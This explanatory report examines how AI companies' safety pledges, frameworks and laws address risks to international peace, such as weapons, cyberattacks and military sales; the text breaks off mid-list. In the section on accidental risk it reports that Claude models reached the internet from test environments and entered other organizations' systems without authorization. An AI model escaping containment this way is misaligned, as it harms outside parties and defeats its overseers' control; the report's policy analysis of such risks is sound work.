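# Do AI companies' safety commitments cover risks to international peace and security?

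## What have AI companies promised, and what counts as a risk to peace and security?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Since 2023 they have made public promises about the severe risks of those models. They have signed pledges at governments' invitation and published documents on how they test and safeguard their models. They have also written rules for their customers and agreed contract terms with the states that buy from them.

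These commitments cover some misuse by outsiders well, especially help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Military use by states falls mostly under separate rules and contracts. The commitments hardly address rivalry between states, including arms races.

### Misuse, accidents and structural change

A risk to international peace and security is a risk of armed conflict, escalation, weapons proliferation, or serious harm by one state or armed group to another state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN's disarmament office spent three years examining how civilian AI could contribute to such risks. The resulting study, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), sorts the risks by cause, using a division that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out in 2019.

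Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find harmful. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones. DJI has publicly said it opposes any weaponization of its products, yet fighters have used its drones on a massive scale in many conflicts, including the war in Ukraine. An AI developer can watch for abuse and cut users off when its model runs on its own servers. It largely loses this control if it lets anyone download the model, much as a drone maker loses control of a drone once it is sold.

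Accidental risk arises when the intended use of a system has unintended effects. The system may fail, or it may work as designed and still do harm, as when social media's recommendation algorithms gave people the content they liked and deepened political polarization. AI developers have also had accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. If one of those systems had belonged to a foreign defence ministry, its officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company and had to guess at the intent. Boulanin and colleagues worry that if AI-generated falsehoods have already eroded trust in official information, a government will find it harder to calm public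 demands for retaliation after a large cyber incident.

Structural risk comes from how AI changes relations between and within states, even when nobody abuses a system and no system fails. For example, the United States restricted China's access to certain AI chips, and China responded in part with a UN General Assembly resolution that criticized multilateral export controls. No developer could have prevented that exchange by testing its model more carefully, which is a large part of why company commitments do so little to address this kind of risk.

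Experts agree far more about misuse than about accidental or structural risks. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI report that specialists accept that misuse happens but disagree about how bad it will get. For accidental and structural risks, they dispute both likelihood and severity. The researchers also asked a small group of experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the top score to political uses such as deception, persuasion and surveillance, 9 of 15 gave it to cyberattacks, and only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. The group is too small to be conclusive, but it was most concerned about political uses, whereas the pledges cover weapons and cyberattacks in detail and treat political manipulation mostly as a problem of labelling AI-generated content.

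### Dual use, and why a military customer is not a misuser

The term "dual use" has changed in meaning. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful purposes. Arms control and export control officials now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it is used even more loosely for technologies that have a good intended use and a harmful one that their developers did not intend, such as cybercrime or political influence operations.

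Many ordinary goods are dual-use in some sense. The SIPRI study gives the example of Toyota's pick-up trucks, which became the favoured vehicles of ISIS. Boulanin and colleagues think AI differs from such goods in degree and perhaps in kind. It lowers the skill needed for a sophisticated attack and lets a small group work at a much larger scale. It may also open new routes to harm. In one experiment, researchers showed that a generative system could design new toxic molecules. Experts disagree about how much this matters for weapons. AI researchers tend to stress that models make dangerous knowledge easier to get, while biosecurity specialists answer that turning a recipe into a weapon still takes intent, money and practical capability.

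Whether a use counts as misuse depends on what the developer intended. If a developer sells its model to a defence ministry for planning operations, the developer intended that use, so it is not misuse, however much it harms another country. The use can still cause an accident or push a rival into buying similar systems, but promises focused on stopping misuse will not cover it.

Autonomous weapon systems show how closely civilian and military AI can be related. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A commercial drone that can navigate by itself and follow a person already has some of the parts, but it isn't an autonomous weapon because it doesn't choose whom to attack or carry a weapon. Diplomats have mostly discussed civilian and military AI separately. Boulanin and colleagues note that talks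 on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have covered only military AI. The negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponization of civilian AI because military matters were outside their scope. The pledges that companies signed developed on the civilian side of this division.

### The White House commitments, 2023

Seven companies made the earliest of the main pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Palantir and Scale AI already supplied the US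 military.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the pledge, contains eight commitments. The most important for international security is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Companies promised to give significant attention to how a model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons (the list omits nuclear weapons) and how it could help find and exploit software flaws. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever holds them run it. Other commitments cover sharing information about dangerous capabilities, marking AI-generated audio and images, and reporting what a model should and should not do.

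The commitments are not legally binding. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of mid-2023. They mention "national security" several times, always as something to protect from dangerous models or careless developers. They do not mention military use or armed conflict, even though two defence suppliers signed them. The administration consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments, but not those of China or Russia.

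### The G7 code of conduct, 2023

The Group of Seven, a club of large industrial democracies, took a wider approach under Japan's presidency. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, hosted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 11 actions for any organization that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. The European Commission (2023) published the code on 30 October 2023 as voluntary guidance.

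Much of the code closely follows the White House text, but it adds nuclear risks to the weapons risks that developers should test for, with an explicit reference to non-state actors. Developers should also examine whether a system could interfere with critical infrastructure, spread disinformation, or set off a chain reaction that affects an entire city. They should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or promote criminal misuse.

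The code mentions states mainly as regulators and as bearers of duties under international human rights law. It omits international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Like the White House text, it does not mention military use or armed conflict.

Nobody signs the code, although some of its wording ("organizations commit to") implies that organizations have. The nearest thing to a list of signatories is a reporting scheme run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD relaunched the scheme in a simpler version in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have filed reports, but neither Meta nor xAI appears by name in the OECD's register. Companies write their own reports, and the OECD publishes them without verifying them. It warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance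 with the code.

### The Seoul commitments, 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a pledge signed by a more international group of companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies: the seven original White House signatories, IBM, xAI, Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

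The Seoul pledge is voluntary, like the earlier ones, but it commits companies to more. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, each company undertakes to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The company must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

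The earlier texts name weapons and cyberattacks, but the Seoul text doesn't mention weapons, military use, conflict or any other specific type of harm. It refers to "severe risks" and lets each company decide what those are. A company could set a threshold for escalation between nuclear powers or ignore the subject, and either choice would be consistent with the pledge.

One clause does point toward international security. Thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is party, and the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons would seem to qualify. But the same pledge gives the home government a privileged position. Where appropriate, companies should seek its views on thresholds and share with it the more detailed information that they cannot make public. This makes sense for a risk such as terrorism, because the government and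 the company want the same thing, but it works less well when the danger to another country comes from the home government itself.

Rival states have at least encouraged similar promises. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made a domestic pledge that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged strongly similar to the Seoul text. They pledged to red-team their models for severe threats and be open about what the models can do. The Chinese companies and the Seoul signatories made these promises about their own models, but neither group promised anything to the other.

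Later pledges have not filled the gap. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies agreed to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that national security risks were discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control: monitoring of models for dangers that include cyber, biological and chemical threats, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of the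 four layers deals with military customers.

### Pledge, safety framework, usage policy and contract

A pledge is a promise that several companies make in the same words, usually to governments. A company that breaks a pledge loses some of its reputation and perhaps some goodwill with governments.

A safety framework is a company's document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey published and updated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate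 Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. The company enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts, and can usually change it at any time. A contract binds the company and one customer, and either side can go to court over it. A company and a large government buyer may negotiate terms that differ from the published policy, and the public may never see those terms.

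### One cyberattack under three users

Suppose a model helps someone plan an attack on a power company's network. If the user is a criminal, most of the developer's safety measures apply. The pledges led the developer to test for cyber capabilities, and its safety framework determines how strong the safeguards must be before release. The usage policy forbids the attack, and the developer enforces that policy through its safety stack, meaning the trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access controls it runs around a deployed model. These defences can fail. According to Boulanin and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threatening notes. Even so, this was clearly misuse under Anthropic's rules.

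A foreign intelligence service that opens an account under a false name breaks the same usage policy and faces the same safeguards as a criminal gang, but it has more money and patience and need not fear arrest at home. It can also try to steal the model's weights. If it succeeds, it can run the model on its own machines, where the company can't monitor its use or enforce the usage policy. The promises most relevant to theft are those on insider threats and information security, which the White House, G7 and Seoul texts all contain.

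When the user is the developer's own government, the company is a supplier, and the contract determines which uses are allowed. The contract may repeat the published usage policy or loosen it. It may also contain a lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. A cyber operation that is lawful for the state conducting it is often a crime in the state it targets. The company's safety framework offers little help, because the usual threat model, as METR summarizes it, is about "malicious actors", and few companies would describe their own defence ministry that way. A company that objects to the operation needs a red line, a use it will not permit for any customer, written into the contract before the government signs.

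## What do governments and international bodies expect companies to do?

Governments and international bodies expect companies to look for the harm their models could do, reduce it before release and let outsiders check the work. The enforceable rules cover military use the least. The UN's human rights principles apply to a company that sells to an army but create no legal duty. The European Union's AI Act and California's law both carry fines, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and California's law does not require developers to assess risks from lawful federal activity.

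### Responsible innovation in three steps

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), base their advice on responsible innovation, which means identifying, evaluating and reducing a technology's harms during its development. They describe it as a method rather than a fixed set of rules, so it can apply to a company developing a chatbot as well as a university developing a robot.

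The first step is to identify the risks and benefits of the work. Suppose a university laboratory has written an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones and plans to post the code publicly on GitHub. The researchers may be thinking of crop surveys, but armies and armed groups could download the same code. Doctoral students in SIPRI's workshops said it takes quite some imagination to see how theoretical work could cause harm. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend seeking outside help, such as from a university ethics board or colleagues in law and the social sciences. Many universities have ethics boards, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior researchers often don't.

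The second step is to evaluate how likely each harm is and how large it could be. The laboratory would ask how much its code adds to what an armed group can already do with commercial drones. Even specialists find such questions hard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has noted that it is difficult to decide when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to make a biological weapon. The answer also depends on whom the company asks, because experts tend to give more weight to dangers closest to their own field.

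In the third step, the developers use these findings to change the system's design or how they release it. The laboratory could publish a version with fewer functions, or share the full code only with trusted partners. A drone maker can program its aircraft to stay out of sensitive areas. The researchers who showed that a generative system could design toxic molecules described the general logic of their experiment but withheld the details.

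Boulanin and colleagues argue that this method could prevent or reduce most of the risks they describe, whatever the cause. They admit that it is not a cure-all and that a team looking for one kind of harm will not automatically find another. Their claim is most convincing for misuse, where a developer can often find a specific safeguard. It is weaker for structural risk, because the third step can lower one danger and raise another. If the laboratory withholds its code, it denies a tool to armed groups but also to countries without a drone industry. They warn that states feeling left behind may turn to destabilizing military programmes. The method has no rule for choosing between those outcomes.

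UNODA argues that AI practitioners are particularly well placed to reduce these risks because of their place in a system's life cycle, even though they find unintended consequences hard to foresee. It has published practical guidance with SIPRI, and its *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) is meant to help practitioners deal with the diversion and misuse of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors". This aim is narrower than the three steps allow, and it leaves out customers a company has chosen and approved.

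### Why SIPRI thinks self-governance is not enough

Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts from universities, companies, governments and international organizations between 2022 and 2025. They held seven themed dialogues, six closed-door roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students, four roundtables with professors and two public panels. Staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Anthropic took part.

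These meetings are good evidence of what people in the industry think, because company staff could speak without being named in print. They are weaker evidence of how well company safeguards work, because the companies were describing their own record when they told the researchers that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse.

Responsible innovation is a collective action problem. Every company would gain in the long run if all of them developed AI carefully, but each has a reason to release its own product first. A company that spends three more months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. OpenAI researchers warned years ago that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

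Boulanin and colleagues give several examples of how quickly companies can become less cautious. The release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to ship their own products sooner. Many of OpenAI's safety staff later left over disagreements about how carefully the company was evaluating risks. In early 2025, a new US administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on safe AI, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that some companies' safeguards were partisan and harmed innovation. Around the same time, Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions. The timing does not prove that politics caused each change, but these examples suggest that voluntary safeguards may not last under commercial or political pressure.

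SIPRI wants large companies to reveal more about how they assess risks, including how far they rely on outside experts and governments to judge political misuse, cyberattacks and weapons development. It also wants them to let vetted outsiders test models with the safety restrictions switched off, and to pay for independent research on better tests. In one closed-door meeting, company representatives objected that detailed disclosure could show attackers how to get around the safeguards. They preferred to share such information with one another and with government AI institutes. The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to keep some test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish who ran a test and how the result affected a release.

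Many small companies told SIPRI that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they had few or no staff to deal with them. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen buyers. Boulanin and colleagues advise these companies to use existing free material and to ask third parties for help. They also want industry bodies to write guidance that suits small firms. This matters for security because a small firm's navigation software for drones may be closer to use in a weapon than a large firm's chatbot.

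SIPRI asks states to build public facilities for testing models, help small companies and support university teaching on responsible innovation. It asks international organizations to coordinate their work and help countries that cannot test models themselves. It also wants the UN's new scientific panel on AI to keep peace and security as a standing item on its agenda.

The study is about civilian AI, so none of the requests to industry deals with sales to armed forces. The UN's work on business and human rights has the fullest guidance on such sales.

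### The UN Guiding Principles and sales to armies

*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), written by a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, gives states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies and gives companies a responsibility to respect human rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles the same year. They are not a treaty, and a victim cannot sue a company simply for ignoring them.

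A company's responsibility depends on its connection to a harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to repair the damage. If a customer does the harm with the company's product and the company did not contribute, it should use whatever influence it has to make the customer stop. Companies are supposed to find such problems through human rights due diligence, which means assessing who could be hurt, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. In armed conflict, they should also respect international humanitarian law.

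Suppose an army uses a language model to summarize intelligence reports, and an error in a summary leads the army to bomb an apartment building. If the model's developer had licensed a general-purpose model and had no reason to expect this use, the harm is probably only linked to its product. If its engineers had adapted the model for choosing targets and had ignored high error rates in testing, the company may have contributed to the harm. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project on technology companies, confirms that a company can contribute to harm that someone else causes with its product. Whether a company has contributed therefore depends partly on its decisions about design, promotion and licensing.

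*Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, says the principles do apply to sales to armies. The Working Group, a panel of experts that promotes the principles, defines the arms sector broadly enough to include software and cloud services that can be used together with weapons. A frontier developer whose model helps an army plan strikes would fit that definition even if it has never made a weapon.

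The Working Group rejects the argument, made by many arms companies, that they have done enough once their home government has approved a sale. It says a company's responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations. It also gives reasons to doubt the state's judgement. Governments depend on arms companies for their own defence, value the jobs they provide and use arms sales to support allies. Senior defence officials often later work for these companies. The Working Group's note begins with the war in Yemen, during which governments kept approving arms exports although UN experts had found that some coalition airstrikes may have been war crimes.

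Arms trade law leaves further gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional weapons and doesn't specifically mention dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their export controls, lists many dual-use technologies but is not legally binding. Export controls also rarely apply when a company sells to its own country's army, because nothing crosses a border. The Working Group's examples are mostly exports, but it asks companies to carry out due diligence in all cases, whatever the state has licensed, and this would cover a US developer's sale to the Pentagon.

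The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020) calls for "heightened" due diligence where there is armed conflict, including when a customer is at war. But a company may not know what a military customer is doing with its product. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and civil society organizations, discussed this problem at a 2026 members' meeting. GNI's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) advises companies to study a government's human rights record and to consider before the sale whether they will have any meaningful way to prevent misuse. Civil society experts at the meeting also recommended contracts that let the company withdraw if the government breaks the terms or violates international law.

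Outsiders sometimes learn how a product is being used when its supplier cannot. In 2025 Microsoft investigated allegations that an Israeli military unit had used its services to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza. Microsoft published its findings. As GNI points out, a company can investigate a claim about a specific product, customer and harm far more easily than a general claim that its services cause harm. Outsiders are unlikely to have such details when the work is classified.

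The Guiding Principles are also limited to harm to people, and better due diligence would not change that. If an army buys a model from one company and a neighbouring state responds by buying one from another, both countries may become less safe without either company having affected anyone's rights.

### Civilian forums and military forums

Boulanin and colleagues describe risks from civilian AI as falling "between institutional chairs" at the UN. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and UNODA each handle part of the subject, and none has a mandate for all of it. National governments divide the work in a similar way. The economy ministry usually promotes responsible AI, a cybersecurity agency deals with hacking, and the foreign or defence ministry deals with weapons of mass destruction. A company may receive conflicting requests from two parts of the same government.

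Civilian forums usually leave out military use on purpose. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) acknowledges that military applications are an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its scope. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, published the report in November. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax.

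An assessment of how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks found large gaps even within civilian AI. Most countries had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference wants governments and companies to coordinate their safety tests, make safety commitments verifiable and share incident reports. All three would be useful in a crisis between states. For example, an agreed reporting channel could help a developer's government explain an accidental intrusion before the other side retaliated. But a channel that excluded military incidents would miss some of the most dangerous cases.

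Military forums address states first. In the longest-running of these, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, countries endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new technologies in any weapon system. Companies would do much of that work, but the principles leave states to require it of them. States must also determine whether a new weapon would break international law.

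In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asking the Secretary-General to collect the views of states. Industry, civil society and scientists could also submit views, but the resolution gave companies no duties.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have gone further in involving industry. They began in The Hague in 2023 and led to a Global Commission, GC REAIM. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives general guidance for the whole life of an AI system and specific guidance for states, militaries and industry. It treats military suppliers' design choices, as well as armies' decisions in the field, as part of the problem. But the commission can only advise, and governments have been reluctant to commit even to voluntary principles. At the third REAIM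 summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were among those that did not endorse it.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's lawmakers exempted these systems because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU's treaties, and because they considered international law the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

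The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. The Act still covers a system that a company sells to both hospitals and a defence ministry, but not a separate version built only for the ministry. A company can therefore have strict duties under the Act for its public chatbot and none for a military product based on the same model.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties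 began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties cover dangers to international security, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. But a provider must look for systemic risks "at Union level", so a danger that affected only countries outside the EU might not count.

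The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary and carries no financial penalties of its own, as Boulanin and colleagues stress, and Meta refused to sign it. The Act's requirements are still binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission how it meets them.

EU lawmakers debated whether the law should require companies to evaluate how their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Boulanin and colleagues, AI companies lobbied against legal requirements, and member states agreed to a code on the condition that it be voluntary. One reported reason was that methods for testing models were too immature for any to be mandatory. This argument has some merit, because a test written into law in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. But the EU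 could avoid this problem by requiring a result and letting the testing method change, which is roughly what the Act and the code now do together.

### State laws in the United States

In the United States, binding rules for frontier developers come mainly from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

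The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Many acts of war would pass the threshold for deaths or damage, but the definition excludes any risk from lawful federal government activity. If a US agency uses a model in a lawful cyber operation that disables another country's power grid, the developer doesn't have to treat that use as a catastrophic risk in its framework. The exception doesn't mention foreign governments, so the same operation by another country's army could still count as a catastrophic risk.

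New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could tell the public whether a developer follows its own framework. But if the framework doesn't cover military customers, the developer could pass the audit without anyone examining its sales to them.

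All three states regulate the developer and not the government that buys from it. They have little choice, because a US state has no power over how the federal armed forces fight. Only federal law or an international agreement could regulate that.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants such an agreement, but so far it has not sought one about military use. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to conclude it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

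Burnham's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. His warning drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute said current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also forecast that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said this forecast was highly uncertain.

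10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine, and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". Burnham has already asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

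The proposal does not mention military use, even though "human control" is also a central phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that a person should decide on an attack or at least be able to stop it. Burnham uses the phrase to mean control over the development and behaviour of AI in general. A compact based on his first guardrail could in principle cover military systems too, but negotiators would have to say so, and governments that want to remain free to use AI militarily would have a reason to object. The phrase "bad actors" is also easier to apply to criminals than to a G20 member's own intelligence service.

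Other G20 members may want a different kind of agreement. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published in September, opens with AI's promise for productivity, factories and economic growth. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Without US support, a compact would have little power over most of the companies that Burnham wants to influence.

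### National or international, voluntary or binding?

Large AI companies generally accept that governments have a role. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for instance, have publicly supported national AI safety institutes. The disagreement is about how much governments should require and which institutions should decide.

In private roundtables with Boulanin and colleagues in 2025, the largest companies said they preferred light regulation at the national level. They thought international coordination could spare them conflicting rules and close loopholes, but doubted that a UN-led body could react quickly enough. Scholars and civil society representatives also suspected a financial motive, since an international regime could be expensive to comply with and restrict what companies may do. The two explanations can both be true, since the UN's talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more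 than a decade and companies save money when they avoid regulation.

People from countries with little AI development tend to be more supportive of international rules. They cannot influence a US developer by voting in US elections or passing a law at home, and many see an international regime as the only way to correct some of AI's effects on poorer countries.

National regulation is particularly weak against risks to international peace because the government that writes the rules may also be the company's military customer, and it has little reason to restrict its own use of AI to protect people in other countries. International rules would give those people's governments a say but would need the consent of the same powerful states, which have so far refused to accept many limits.

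AI companies prefer voluntary pledges, which they can adapt as the technology changes, to binding rules. They argue that they understand their models better than regulators do and that heavy regulation would help competitors in countries with looser laws. Critics respond that companies can also change a pledge when it becomes inconvenient. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI firms must not govern themselves. Boulanin and colleagues at least partly agree with the critics. They think the speed at which companies have released new models supports the concern that self-governance will miss some risks or address them too late.

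AI companies disagree on this question. IBTimes UK reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation that include testing, audits and independent evaluators. Such laws would make it harder for careless companies to undercut careful ones, but they would not by themselves determine what military customers may do with a model that passes the tests.

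Boulanin and colleagues think governments can act without waiting for a treaty or a new international agency. They suggest that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) could form a joint working group to connect the separate treaty processes on chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons. Countries could also pool their experts and facilities for testing models, perhaps through the International Telecommunication Union. Rival states might accept this more readily than limits on their armed forces, because each has an interest in keeping weapons knowledge away from terrorists. A country without its own laboratory could then learn, without relying on the developer or its government, whether a commercial model helps people make nerve agents.

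## Which of these risks do the safety frameworks name?

Company safety frameworks deal mainly with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Few set a threshold for influence operations, and none of eight leading frameworks sets one for autonomous weapons, military targeting or escalation between states. The companies wrote their frameworks mostly with terrorists, criminals and small teams in mind. Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programmes in 2025 but has since dropped it. No company lists harm by its own government as a risk.

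### How a framework works

METR came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Most companies have since followed the same basic design. A company lists the kinds of harm it considers severe enough to need special rules, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds, adds safeguards to any model that crosses one, and then decides whether to release the model.

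This design lets a company match its precautions to the danger. Strict safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate work, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about a virus, so it makes sense to save them for models that could really help an attacker. But a threshold is based only on what a model can do, so it doesn't help the company decide which customers should have the model, which is often the main question when an army wants to buy it.

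Google DeepMind's main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, are for severe harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, welcomed the earlier warning these levels give, but pointed out that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how a significant chemical or biological attack differs from a severe one.

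Anthropic has moved further from the original design. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy's thresholds still determine which dangers Anthropic must analyse in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Crossing a threshold no longer automatically obliges it to pause,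 but it keeps some promises to delay that depend on what its competitors do.

### A biological weapons threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (currently version 2, dated 15 April 2025) describes the whole process in the most detail. Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to release it to the public.

OpenAI has already decided that biological weapons deserve a threshold, because they meet five criteria:

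- There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
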